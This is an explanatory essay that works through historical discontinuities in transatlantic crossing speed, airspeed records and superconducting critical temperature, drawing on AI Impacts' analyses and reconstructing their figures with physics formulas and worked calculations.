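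AI Impacts does not score jumps between 1493 and 1841, so it gives no figure for steam. For most of that period, its only data come from a database of more than 36,000 slave ship voyages. Three of those voyages set speed records, and they were so much faster than the rest that AI Impacts suspects errors or unusual ships.

Aircraft also made less difference to journeys round the world. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the 1931 jump at 40.5 years of progress at the previous rate, on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 100 years for Alcock and Brown's flight. Limited range was probably less of a barrier because travellers could land to refuel. The round-the-world record had also been improving faster than the Atlantic one before the jump, by about 2.3 per cent a year.

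AI Impacts explains the 1919 discontinuity differently, suggesting that a fundamentally new means of travel tends to bring one. The novelty of aeroplanes helps to explain why they were improving so quickly, but not why that improvement reached the Atlantic record all at once. Aeroplanes were already sixteen years old in 1919, and the first would not have produced a discontinuity even with unlimited fuel.

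### The R-7 missile

The Soviet R-7 was the first intercontinental ballistic missile. A *ballistic* missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts, like a thrown stone. An R-7 broke up 33 seconds after launch on 12 July 1957, according to RussianSpaceWeb. On 21 August another flew 6,500 kilometres to the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East, but the container for its warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometres above the target, according to The Space Review.

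August 1957 is an early date for the record, because no R-7 had crossed the Atlantic and the one launched that month would not have delivered a working weapon. The missile entered service in February 1959, and using that date instead would shrink the jump by only a year and a half.

AI Impacts could not establish the R-7's exact speed, but thinks it averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely about 10,000. Aircraft had raised the Atlantic record from 138 knots in 1937 to 288 in 1945, an increase of 18 knots a year. At that rate, a missile flying at 10,000 knots was a little over 500 years ahead of the trend, and one flying at 5,000 knots was about 250 years ahead. The jump would be less than 100 years only if the missile flew slower than 2,314 knots.

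The payload series has no record between 1945 and the R-7, though an American B-52 jet bomber flew non-stop around the world in January 1957. This gap matters little. An aircraft crossed the Atlantic at 486 knots in October 1958, and if a bomber had crossed at that speed just before the R-7 flew, the missile would still have been about 530 years early.

However, the R-7 is only 28 years ahead of an exponential trend through the 1937 and 1945 records. The straight line is the better model in this case, because extending it to October 1958 gives about 520 knots, close to the actual 486, whereas the exponential gives more than 900. Two records eight years apart are still weak evidence for a lead of five centuries. The jump is labelled robust because it was so large, with the missile some 35 times as fast as the aircraft record it was measured against.

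### Why an ocean-crossing missile has to be fast

Wings hold an aeroplane up for as long as its fuel lasts, so it can cross an ocean slowly. A ballistic missile has to get across before it falls. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at speed *v* and at an angle *θ* above the horizontal stays up until gravity, *g*, has reversed its upward motion:

time in flight = 2 × v × sin θ ÷ g

Meanwhile it moves forward at a steady v × cos θ. Multiplying the two gives the range:

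range = v² × sin 2θ ÷ g

The range is greatest at a launch angle of 45 degrees, where sin 2θ equals 1 and the formula becomes v² ÷ g. The lowest launch speed needed to cover a distance d is therefore √(gd). For an ocean 2,600 kilometres wide, with g at 9.81 metres per second squared, that is about 5,050 metres per second. The horizontal part of this speed is about 3,570 metres per second, or just under 7,000 knots, and the flight takes 12 minutes.

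AI Impacts used the same reasoning to rule out a slow missile. A missile launched at 45 degrees with a horizontal speed of 2,314 knots has a launch speed of about 3,270 knots and lands within 300 kilometres.

A missile can cross more slowly if it climbs more steeply, because it spends longer in the air. But to cross 2,600 kilometres at 2,314 knots, it would have to climb at about 84 degrees and leave the ground at nearly 11 kilometres a second. That is more than twice the minimum launch speed needed, so nobody trying to cross with the smallest possible rocket would choose this path.

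The real Earth curves away beneath the missile, so the crossing takes less speed than it would on a flat Earth. The standard formula for a round Earth lowers the launch speed for 2,600 kilometres to about 4.6 kilometres a second and the average speed over the ground to about 6,200 knots. The flat-Earth formula's error grows with distance. For the R-7's 6,500 kilometres, it gives a launch speed of 8 kilometres a second, which is fast enough to go into orbit. On a round Earth, 6.4 kilometres a second is enough, with an average of about 8,600 knots over the ground. That is close enough to orbital speed that an intercontinental missile could in theory put a small object into orbit, as *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli* (Siddiqi, 2007) notes.

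The calculation also ignores air resistance, which slows the rocket on its way up and the warhead on its way down, and the few minutes when the engines are burning. Including these would change the answer somewhat, but it would still be far above the 288 knots of the 1945 aircraft.

A missile with enough range to cross the Atlantic must be very fast, but a slow aeroplane with large enough fuel tanks could have crossed without any jump in speed.

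Rockets were faster than aeroplanes for years before they could cross an ocean. Germany's V-2 reached an altitude of 174.6 kilometres in 1944. Without air resistance, a rocket would have to leave the ground at about 3,600 knots to go that high, more than twelve times the 1945 record speed for crossing the Atlantic by air. Launched at the same speed and at 45 degrees, it would have landed about 350 kilometres away.

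Even so, a missile's speed does not guarantee a discontinuity, because aircraft could in principle have become just as fast first. Grace points out that there would have been no jump if rockets had improved only in line with aeroplanes. Rising by 18 knots a year, the aircraft record would have reached 7,000 knots in about 2316, so a missile that first crossed the ocean at that speed in that year would have been on trend. The jump happened because rocket engineers did this some 360 years sooner, and Grace thinks someone following both trends could plausibly have predicted it.

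### The smaller jumps

| Year | Craft | Average knots | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.81 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon*, steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy, converted bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor, airliner | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, airliner | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7, missile (weapons only) | about 10,000 | about 500 |
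| 1973 | Concorde, supersonic airliner (passengers only) | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71, spy plane (passengers only) | 1,569 | 21 |

The *Oregon* only just qualifies. Its builder, William Pearce, installed the most powerful engines he could fit in the hull, which made the ship less comfortable and increased its coal use. It beat the previous record by about one and a half knots, though good weather might account for much of that.

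AI Impacts compares the Condor and the Constellation with the faster trend that began in 1919, which had very few records. The Constellation raised the record by more knots than Alcock and Brown did, but its jump equals only 25 years of progress at that trend's rate. At the liners' rate, it would have equaled more than 500 years.

Concorde's figure could be partly due to missing data, since AI Impacts found no records for the fifteen years before it. The best check uses a subsonic record set in 1979 by an aircraft built in 1965. AI Impacts calculates that if someone had flown that fast in 1965, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead.

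The captain who set the 1979 record seems to have tried for it on little more than a hunch that it was feasible, which suggests that few people were pursuing it by then. Liner companies had competed keenly for the Atlantic record and progressed in small steps. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that jumps are more common on measures that get less attention. The range threshold offers another explanation for the contrast. Liners could already cross the ocean, so every increase in their top crossing speed immediately improved the record.

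### Columbus's second voyage

The largest jump in the table, more than four times the size of the 1919 jump, involved no new technology. Columbus averaged 3.29 knots on his first crossing, in 1492, and 5.81 knots on his second, in 1493. AI Impacts attributes the difference to ordinary variation between voyages, the crew's experience, and the fact that Columbus knew his destination existed the second time.

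The 1,465-year figure comes almost entirely from the earlier trend, which is based on two points: Columbus's first voyage and an estimate of 2.72 knots for around the year 1000, when Vikings were sailing to North America. Speed rises by about half a knot in the five centuries between them, so almost any faster crossing would have been many centuries ahead of the trend. AI Impacts did not label the jump robust. If Columbus had averaged 4 knots on his first voyage instead of 3.29, his second voyage would have been fewer than 500 years ahead.

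## A single jump or a faster rate in airspeed records

An aeroplane has to fly only a few kilometres to set a speed record, so limited range did not keep aircraft out of this series as it kept them from crossing the Atlantic. The official record rose from 26 miles an hour (mph) in 1906 to 2,193 mph in 1976. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) reports only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, made that jump of 19 years in March 1956. The record also rose faster after that flight, by an average of 129 mph a year compared with 16 mph a year before it.

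A single jump and a change of rate can look alike at first. After a jump, progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, while after a change of rate, the record moves further from the old trend every year. We can't distinguish the two by the size of a discontinuity, because it depends only on one record and the trend before it.

### Drag and propeller tips

Drag is the resistance of the air to an aircraft's motion:

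drag = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × drag coefficient

The drag coefficient depends mainly on the aircraft's shape and hardly changes at low speeds, so doubling the speed quadruples the drag. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so the power needed goes up eightfold. An Italian seaplane, the Macchi M.C.72, set a record of 440 mph in 1934 with about 3,100 horsepower. By this rule it would have needed about 8,000 horsepower to reach 606 mph, the first official record after the Second World War.

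The drag coefficient rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 761 mph at sea level and about 660 mph in the cold air at 40,000 feet. An aircraft's *Mach number* is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches Mach 1 before the aircraft does, and shock waves form there. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Transonic Flow* explains that an aircraft can fly supersonically only if it has enough thrust to overcome the peak in drag. The coefficient falls again past the peak, so an aircraft that gets through may be able to fly much faster.

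Propeller tips meet this problem first, because they move in a circle as well as forward:

tip speed = √(forward speed² + rotation speed²)

The tips of a ten-foot propeller turning 1,500 times a minute go round at about 535 mph. They reach the speed of sound when the aircraft is flying at about 540 mph at sea level, or at less than 390 mph at 40,000 feet. Shock waves on the blades then waste much of the engine's power.

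Designers can delay this only briefly by using thinner or slower-turning blades. The record for piston-engined aeroplanes rose from 469 mph in 1939 to 532 mph in 2017, a gain of less than 1 mph a year. Progress must have been slow partly because of a lack of interest, since air forces stopped paying for faster propeller fighters once they had jets.

### A failure predicted in advance

The historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that the jet engine came from a *presumptive anomaly*, an expected failure of the existing technology, whereas engineers often replace a technology after it has failed. By the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied that well-streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound and that propellers would work badly there. Propeller aircraft were still setting speed records when Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in Britain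 in 1930. His early plans were for an aircraft flying at 500 mph at 69,000 feet, faster than any aeroplane had yet flown at any height. Propeller aircraft went on setting records until April 1939, their last before the war, and a German aircraft made the first turbojet flight that August.

Theory had not always favoured the jet. In the early 1920s Buckingham, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, compared it with the propeller at the request of the US Army's air service. He calculated that at 250 mph, which was then about the world record, a jet would burn around four times as much fuel for the same useful work. Part of the reason is that a jet pushes a small amount of air backwards very fast, which leaves a lot of energy behind in the exhaust. The share of the jet's energy that goes into moving the aircraft is roughly:

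efficiency = 2 ÷ (1 + exhaust speed ÷ flight speed)

If the exhaust leaves the engine at 1,200 mph, the jet's propulsive efficiency is 34 per cent at 250 mph and 67 per cent at 600 mph. Buckingham also found that the jet did better at higher speeds, but he saw no prospect of aircraft flying fast enough for it to compete. The case for the jet therefore depended on a forecast about airframes as well as on propeller theory. Constant's account seems right about what Whittle foresaw, but an engineer in 1923 could have accepted the same physics and sensibly stayed with the propeller.

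### The first jets stayed close to the trend

A jet engine has no exposed propeller, and its intake can slow the incoming air before it reaches the compressor blades. A jet also keeps most of its thrust as the aircraft gains speed, while a propeller loses thrust. One might have expected these advantages to produce a large jump in the airspeed record.

The jet engine did not produce a large jump in the airspeed record. In November 1945 a British jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, raised the record from 469 to 606 mph. At the earlier rate of nearly 14 mph a year, that gain equaled ten years of progress, but six and a half years had passed since the last record, so the Meteor was only about three and a half years early. This may be partly because engineers had begun work on the jet well before propellers reached their limit, so it was ready when they needed it. The war complicates this explanation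 because it interrupted official records while greatly increasing the money spent on fast aircraft.

Swept wings came next. In simple theory, only the airflow at right angles to the wing's front edge affects when the drag rises:

effective speed = flight speed × cos(sweep angle)

The American F-86 Sabre had wings swept back by 35 degrees. If a straight wing would meet the steep rise in drag at Mach 0.75, that much sweep would delay the rise to about Mach 0.92 (0.75 divided by 0.82, the cosine of 35 degrees), though real wings gain less. Engineers also added *afterburners*, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust to briefly increase thrust. As fighters adopted both improvements, the record climbed from 606 mph in 1945 to 822 mph in 1955. This was about 22 mph a year, somewhat faster than the average of 16 mph a year since 1906, but none of these steps was close to ten years ahead of the trend.

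### The Fairey Delta 2

By the late 1940s Britain was well behind in supersonic design, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, and its Ministry of Supply asked for a research aircraft to help it catch up. Fairey Aviation built two, each with a Rolls-Royce Avon engine, an afterburner, and a thin, triangular *delta* wing with sharply swept front edges. On 10 March 1956 the test pilot Peter Twiss flew one of them at a record 1,132 mph, about Mach 1.7. An American F-100C fighter had set the previous record of 822 mph less than seven months earlier.

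AI Impacts' figure is easy to reconstruct:

size in years = (1,132 − 822) ÷ 16 − 0.55 ≈ 19

Using the faster rate since 1945 would reduce the jump to about 13 years. An exponential through the 1906 and 1955 records would reduce it to four years, but it fits very badly. It gives 187 mph for 1934, when the record was 440 mph, while the straight line gives 482 mph. The straight line is clearly the better choice, and the Delta 2 counts as a moderate discontinuity.

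Its lead over other aircraft was much shorter than 19 years. An American F-101A reached 1,208 mph 21 months later, in December 1957, and the record kept rising, reaching 2,070 mph with a Lockheed YF-12A in May 1965. The table compares the actual record speeds with two simpler histories, both calculated at 16 mph a year.

| Course of the record | Speed in May 1965 |
|---|---|
| Old rate from 1955, with no Delta 2 | 977 mph |
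| Delta 2 in 1956, then the old rate | 1,278 mph |
| Actual record | 2,070 mph |

The Delta 2's jump accounts for little more than a quarter of the gap between the old trend and the 1965 record. The rest came from faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts' average of 129 mph a year starts from the 1955 record, so it includes the Delta 2's jump. Starting from the Delta 2 instead gives about 103 mph a year, still more than six times the old rate. Measured against that faster rate, the Delta 2 was about two and a half years ahead, so it looks more like the start of a new trend than an isolated jump.

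### Low-altitude rules

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which certifies flying records, also helped determine when supersonic speeds entered the series. For decades pilots had to fly a 3-kilometre course close to the ground, where officials could time them accurately. Contributors to *World speed record rules?*, an online discussion among aviation writers, say that in 1923 pilots had to stay below 50 metres on the course but could dive into it from any height. Al Williams reached 267 mph under these rules that November. One contributor recalls that the FAI responded in January 1924 by limiting the whole flight to an altitude of 400 metres.

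Low flying became a serious handicap in the 1950s. Air at 40,000 feet is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft meets about a quarter of the drag at the same speed and drag coefficient. Jet engines also lose thrust in thin air, which cancels part of the benefit. Pilots flying near the ground raised the record six times in 1952 and 1953, but only from 671 to 755 mph, close to the speed of sound. American pilots made all four of their record flights in those years at the Salton Sea in the California desert. Sound travels faster in hot air, so the rise in drag near the speed of sound starts at a higher airspeed there.

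The Super Sabre Society's *Today in History* says the F-100C's flight in August 1955 set the first supersonic record, and that it was the first record flown at high altitude because fast runs near the ground had become too dangerous. FAI's *H.A. Hanes (USA)* lists that flight under a different category, speed over a straight course of 15 to 25 kilometres, where FAI also lists Twiss's flight. The Delta 2's high-altitude record is therefore being compared with a trend in which all but one of the records were set near the ground.

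The new course alone did not produce a jump. The F-100C beat the 1953 record by only 67 mph, which put it two or three years ahead of the trend. But aircraft had flown supersonic at high altitude before 1955, and the old rules had kept those flights out of the record. So some of the Delta 2's 19-year jump is probably progress that engineers had already made.

### Rocket planes dropped from bombers

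The clearest evidence of that earlier progress comes from American research planes that a bomber carried up and released. Because they didn't use fuel for take-off and the climb, they had more for a few minutes of rocket power. Chuck Yeager passed Mach 1 in the Bell X-1 in October 1947 at about 670 mph, and reached 891 mph three weeks later. On 20 November 1953, Scott Crossfield flew the Douglas D-558-2 just beyond Mach 2, at about 1,291 mph. Yeager reached about 1,610 mph in the X-1A on 12 December.

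None of these flights is in AI Impacts' series. AI Impacts took the series from an unverified Wikipedia list and understands it to cover crewed aircraft that can take off under their own power. The FAI has a separate kind of record for aeroplanes launched from a carrier aircraft.

If the series includes planes like the X-1 and X-1A, the Delta 2's 1,132 mph was not a record in 1956, so its jump disappears and others appear. The X-1's 891 mph was about 14 years ahead of the trend since 1906. The X-1A was about 12 years ahead at the average rate since 1906, but only about five years ahead at the rate since the X-1.

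Even the X-1's jump depends on which flights count. A German rocket fighter, the Messerschmitt Me 163, secretly reached about 702 mph in a dive in July 1944. Counting that flight cuts the X-1's lead to about seven years. An earlier version of the same fighter had reached 624 mph in October 1941, about nine years ahead of the pre-war trend and just short of a discontinuity.

The change in rate depends much less on these choices. The X-15, the fastest of the air-launched planes, reached 4,519 mph in October 1967. That is an average gain of about 180 mph a year from the X-1's 891 mph in 1947, compared with about 15 mph a year in the official record up to August 1947. Counting the rocket planes makes the increase in rate larger and moves it about eight years earlier.

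Leaving out the rocket planes makes sense when measuring how quickly useful aircraft improved, because a plane that needs a bomber to lift it and runs out of fuel within minutes is of little use for transport or fighting. But the rocket planes matter a great deal when judging whether engineers in 1956 should have been surprised that a person could fly at 1,132 mph, since Crossfield and Yeager had already flown faster in them.

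### Fifty years without a faster official record

On 28 July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, a spy plane, set the current record of 2,193 mph. The SR-71 had first flown in 1964 and was a close relative of the YF-12A, which had held the record since 1965. The record rose by only 123 mph between 1965 and 1976, or 11 mph a year, which is slower than the average before 1955. No aircraft designed since the early 1960s has held the record.

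Heat is one reason to expect slower progress. Air that comes to rest against a fast aircraft warms up by an amount that grows with the square of the Mach number:

temperature at the nose = outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × Mach number²)

This formula uses temperatures in kelvins, and high-altitude air is at about 217 kelvins, or −56 °C. The nose of an aircraft reaches about 70 °C at Mach 1.7, 415 °C at Mach 3.3 and more than 1,000 °C at Mach 5. Aluminium loses too much strength well before 415 °C, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium. The air entering a jet engine heats up in the same way, so the engine can add less heat from fuel before the turbine blades get too hot.

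But heat does not explain why the record stopped rising completely. The crewed, rocket-powered X-15 had already flown twice as fast as the SR-71, and in 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph with an air-breathing engine. The SR-71 itself may have been able to fly faster, since Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* that its airframe could go beyond its known top speed.

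Falling demand probably matters at least as much. Ballistic missiles could deliver weapons faster than any bomber, and satellites could photograph a country without sending a pilot over it. Air forces then had little reason to pay for a crewed jet that was a few hundred miles an hour faster.

As of early December 2026, no flight has changed the record. The SR-71 last flew on 9 October 1999, and NASA has since removed one from display (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026, *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*). Aviation Week's *NASA Asked Several Former SR-71A Staffers To Help Secret Restart* (2026) reports a NASA project to return an SR-71A to flight. In an interview, NASA's head deflected a question about the missing aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *New X-Plane To Be Announced At Max Power Airshow*). The new research programme he announced on 4 November is subsonic (Aviation Week,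 2026, *NASA Announces X-70 Program, Promises More Coming*).

The fast aircraft flown in 2026 were either too slow for the record or the wrong kind of aircraft. NASA's crewed X-59, built to make supersonic flight quieter, reached its target speed of about Mach 1.4 in June (Cameron, 2026, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*). The start-up Hermeus's jet-powered drone first went supersonic in May, and the company hopes to push its next version past Mach 2 (Trevithick, 2026, *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*). Stratolaunch's Talon-A can travel at Mach 5 and has made more than ten flights (Wall, 2026, *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone*), but it carries no pilot and launches from a larger aircraft.

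Despite the long stall, the record is still ahead of the trend that ended in 1955. If the record had kept rising by 16 mph a year after 1955, it would have reached only about 1,960 mph by December 2026 and would not pass the SR-71's record until about 2041.

### Jet cars

Jet-powered cars took the land speed record much later. In August 1963 Craig Breedlove averaged just over 400 mph at the Bonneville Salt Flats in *Spirit of America*, a three-wheeled car with an engine from an F-86 Sabre, the fighter that had held the airspeed record fifteen years earlier. No car powered through its wheels has held the land speed record since 1964.

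Like the Meteor, the first jet car was not a discontinuity. AI Impacts (2019) found that the rate of progress rose from 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car, in 1964, to 164 mph a year from then through 1965. It also found jumps of 12 and 13 years in that period, at the third and fourth jet-car records.

The land speed record's rate of growth rose about ninetyfold, compared with eightfold for the airspeed record, but the faster growth lasted only about a year. Car builders could buy engines that air forces had spent two decades developing, so they benefited from that progress all at once. After Breedlove passed 600 mph in November 1965, the record rose by about 5 mph a year to reach 763 mph in 1997, and no car has beaten it since.

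## A new class of material in superconducting temperature

An ordinary wire resists an electric current and turns some of the current's energy into heat. A superconductor loses all its resistance below its *critical temperature*. Since 1911 physicists have tracked the highest critical temperature of any known material, in kelvins (K), which start at absolute zero, or −273 °C.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports a large jump in 1987, when a ceramic raised the record from 35 K to 93 K. The record jumped because most physicists had been searching among metals, and a few began to search elsewhere. Ceramics had no threshold to pass first, unlike aeroplanes, which for years lacked the range to compete for the Atlantic speed record. Chemists could already make similar ceramics, and any superconductor has a critical temperature that can be compared with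 the record.

### From mercury to niobium and germanium

The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury cooled to 4.2 K. Over the next six decades, researchers tested metals and their compounds, and the record rose slowly. Niobium nitride reached 16 K in 1941, which AI Impacts counts as a 14-year jump. In 1952 George Hardy and John Hulm found a compound of vanadium and silicon that superconducted at 17 K. *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* (Khurana, 1987) reports that compounds with the same crystal structure held the record from then on. The last was a thin film of niobium and germanium, in which John Gavaler of the Westinghouse laboratories achieved superconductivity at 23.2 K in 1973. The record had risen by 19 K in 62 years, or about 0.31 K a year.

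Bernd Matthias, who found many of the new compounds, wrote in 1971 that raising the 21 K limit by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 would revolutionise technology. After 1973, however, the record temperature did not rise for 13 years.

### How electrons pair

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the standard explanation of superconductivity, known as BCS theory after their initials. Electrons repel each other, but inside a crystal they can also attract each other indirectly. A passing electron pulls the positively charged ions slightly towards it. The ions are heavy and spring back slowly, so a patch of extra positive charge remains briefly behind the electron and attracts another electron.

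The attraction binds electrons of opposite momentum and spin into pairs. All the pairs move together, so the small disturbances that scatter single electrons in an ordinary metal do not slow them. Heat breaks the pairs apart, and at the critical temperature none are left.

Physicists call the vibrations of the ions *phonons*. When the pull between electrons and phonons is weak, BCS theory gives:

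critical temperature ≈ 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

Here θ is the crystal's highest vibration frequency, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and phonons. If θ is 300 K, a coupling of 0.3 gives a critical temperature of 12 K and a coupling of 0.4 gives 28 K. A stiffer crystal or a stronger coupling would raise the critical temperature further, and the formula sets no limit at 30 K.

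### Where the 30 K ceiling came from

Many physicists nevertheless believed in such a ceiling. BCS theory "is widely interpreted" as limiting superconductivity to about 30 K, according to Physics World's *Temperatures rising*. In *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* (Riordon 2003), Ching-Wu Chu of the University of Houston said most of the field thought higher temperatures were impossible because the crystal would become unstable. The limit came from further arguments about how large θ and λ can be in a real material.

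Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson made the best-known case in 1972. One of their points, as Anderson explained it to Khurana, was that raising θ lowers λ. In a stiffer crystal the ions vibrate faster, but they also move less when an electron passes, so the attraction falls with the square of the frequency. Very strong coupling causes a different problem, because it softens the vibrations until the crystal changes shape.

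Cohen later returned to the subject in Moussa and Cohen (2006), *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*. Part of the 1972 case rested on a formula by William McMillan, in which the critical temperature levels off as the coupling grows. Moussa and Cohen point out that this formula holds only up to a λ of about 1. At much stronger coupling, and ignoring the electrons' direct repulsion, the standard theory gives:

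critical temperature ≈ 0.18 × ω × √λ

where ω is a typical vibration frequency, again expressed as a temperature. According to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025), this works rather well once λ is above 1.5 or 2. With ω at 300 K and λ at 2, it gives 76 K.

Anderson's trade-off still matters at strong coupling. If η stands for how strongly the electrons respond when an ion moves, and M for the mass of the ion, then:

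λ = η ÷ (M × ω²)

Substituting this into the previous formula cancels the frequency and leaves:

critical temperature ∝ √(η ÷ M)

Stiffening the crystal therefore does not raise the superconducting temperature by itself, but lighter ions and a stronger response from the electrons do. The resulting limit depends on the material, so no single number applies to all of them. Instability also sets a limit, but that too differs from one material to another.

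Another argument, by Cohen and Anderson, put the limit at only about 10 K, based on how a stable material should respond to electric charge. According to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*, the argument treated the metal as too uniform, and *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature* (2021) calls their paper simply wrong. McMillan's own estimate was 30 to 40 K, which *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* traces to the particular metals he had studied. The Chinese Academy of Sciences gives the "McMillan limit" as about 39 K. These estimates range from about 10 to 40 K, so the ceiling is a rule of thumb about known materials, and BCS theory did not imply it.

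Some physicists had seen this before 1986. Calculations published in 1971 suggested that hydrogen compressed into a metal might superconduct at around 100 K. In 1973 Bardeen and two colleagues proposed that electrons in a metal could pair through an adjoining semiconductor, allowing superconductivity at higher temperatures. Even superconductors that rely on phonons have since exceeded the ceiling. Magnesium diboride, discovered in 2001, superconducts at 39 K without being compressed, and compounds rich in hydrogen superconduct above 200 K under pressure.

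### Bednorz and Müller's copper oxide

Alex Müller, a physicist at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, and his younger colleague Georg Bednorz knew about oxides, most of which are insulators. Müller was not a specialist in raising critical temperatures. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-type oxides* (Bednorz and Müller, 1987), they recall thinking that the record's failure to rise since 1973 was reason enough to abandon metal compounds. Two oxides had also reached critical temperatures of 13 K in the 1970s, surprisingly high for materials with so few mobile electrons.

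Müller looked for oxides with unusually strong coupling. Certain ions, including one form of copper, distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them because this lowers their energy. He reasoned that an electron moving through such a crystal would drag a distortion with it and therefore interact strongly with the vibrations. From 1983 the two men tried compounds of lanthanum, nickel and oxygen, without success. Replacing the lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller ion, also failed.

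In late 1985 Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. The French researchers were interested in catalysts, and according to Chu they had cooled the oxide only to 77 K. Cooling it further would not have revealed superconductivity, because their method did not produce the superconducting compound. Bednorz used a different method, which produced a mixture instead of the French material. In January 1986 the resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks he had adjusted the recipe so that the fall began at 35 K.

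Bednorz and Müller (1986) included the word "possible" in the title *Possible high Tc superconductivity in the Ba−La−Cu−O system* because resistance can fall for other reasons, and they did not yet have the equipment for the decisive test, whether the material expels a magnetic field. The material passed that test in the autumn. No one cited the paper in the rest of 1986, but more than a thousand papers cited it in 1987 (Garisto, 2023).

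### From pressure to yttrium

Groups in Tokyo and Houston confirmed the result at the end of 1986. Several laboratories then replaced the barium with strontium and reached about 40 K. Chu's group in Houston compressed the original material to about 12,000 times atmospheric pressure, and the first signs of superconductivity appeared at 52 K.

Pressure pushes the atoms closer together, and Chu thought a smaller ion might do the same. Yttrium ions have the same charge as lanthanum ions but are smaller. In late January 1987 his collaborator Maw-Kuen Wu and two students at the University of Alabama in Huntsville tested an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper. Chu recalled that few low-temperature laboratories had thermometers calibrated above 25 K, so the Huntsville group checked the result by cooling the sample in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, and found that it superconducted. Wu and colleagues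 (1987) reported in *Physical Review Letters* a stable transition between 80 and 93 K.

The reasoning about pressure led to the right element, but probably for the wrong reason. The Huntsville sample was a green mixture, and other laboratories soon found that the superconductor in it was a black compound, YBa2Cu3O7, or YBCO. Its crystal structure differs from that of Bednorz and Müller's material, so yttrium had done more than shrink the old crystal. Khurana reports that by March, laboratories had replaced yttrium with a series of other elements and still found superconductivity above 90 K, including with lanthanum, the larger ion that yttrium was meant to improve on.

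YBCO was easy to make. Garisto reprints a recipe that needs three powders, a mortar and a pottery kiln. Researchers at Bell Communications Research had prepared samples of yttrium, barium and copper oxide on 3 January, several weeks before the Huntsville test, but did not measure their resistance until 25 February. Two of the samples superconducted at 91 K. Groups in Beijing and Tokyo also reported superconductors near or above 90 K in February, so without Wu and Chu the jump would probably have come only weeks later.

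Phonons do not seem to explain YBCO's high critical temperature. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so if oxygen vibrations alone paired the electrons, replacing ordinary oxygen with the heavier isotope oxygen-18 should have lowered the critical temperature by about 5 K. Bednorz and Müller cite a measured shift of only 0.3 to 0.5 K. The electrons do form pairs, as in BCS theory, but something other than phonons must supply most of the attraction. The supposed ceiling applied only to pairing by phonons, so YBCO did not strictly refute it.

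### Why the first copper oxide counts for so little

AI Impacts' figure for YBCO is easy to reproduce:

past rate = (35 − 4.2) ÷ 75 = 0.41 K a year

size in years = (93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140

Bednorz and Müller's oxide was the conceptual break, and earned them a Nobel Prize within two years, but the same method puts it only 26 years ahead:

past rate = (23.2 − 4.2) ÷ 62 = 0.306 K a year

size in years = (35 − 23.2) ÷ 0.306 − 13 ≈ 26

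The gain of 12 K was modest, and it followed 13 years without progress, which makes the jump smaller relative to the earlier trend. If the oxide had appeared in 1974, it would have been about 38 years ahead of that trend. Grace describes the oxide as surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, and the method does not measure surprise about which kinds of material can superconduct.

Even the figure of 26 years depends on using 35 K, the temperature at which resistance starts to fall. A purer sample in Tokyo reached zero resistance only at 23 K, no higher than the compound of niobium and germanium, so by that stricter standard the first discovery was not a record.

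Grace wonders why the least impressive copper oxide came first. She guesses that there were many unimpressive ones, and that a substance becomes famous only if nobody has already found a better one. A French group did find another copper oxide in 1987, with a critical temperature no higher than 22 K, and few people noticed.

The 140-year figure also depends on which records are counted. The series leaves out the strontium compound, which reached 40 K. Counting it as the previous record puts YBCO about 112 years ahead. If the 52 K that Chu's group measured under pressure also counts, YBCO is only about 65 years ahead and is no longer a large discontinuity. The records from the previous month then account for the rest of the advance.

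A straight line fits the metals' records better than an exponential does. A line through the 1911 and 1973 records gives 16.8 K for 1952, when the record was 17 K, while an exponential through the same two points gives 13 K. Measured against this line, YBCO was more than 210 years early. Against an exponential trend through the 1911 and 1986 records, the jump would be only about 34 years.

### The bismuth compound

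AI Impacts also reports a 10-year jump for an oxide of bismuth, strontium, calcium and copper, which raised the record by 12 K to 105 K. This figure is much less reliable because it depends on averaging progress since 1911. AI Impacts dates the compound to 1987, but Japanese researchers announced their discovery of it in January 1988, about a year after YBCO, and the table subtracts that year.

| Earlier trend | Rate in K a year | Size of the bismuth jump |
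|---|---|---|
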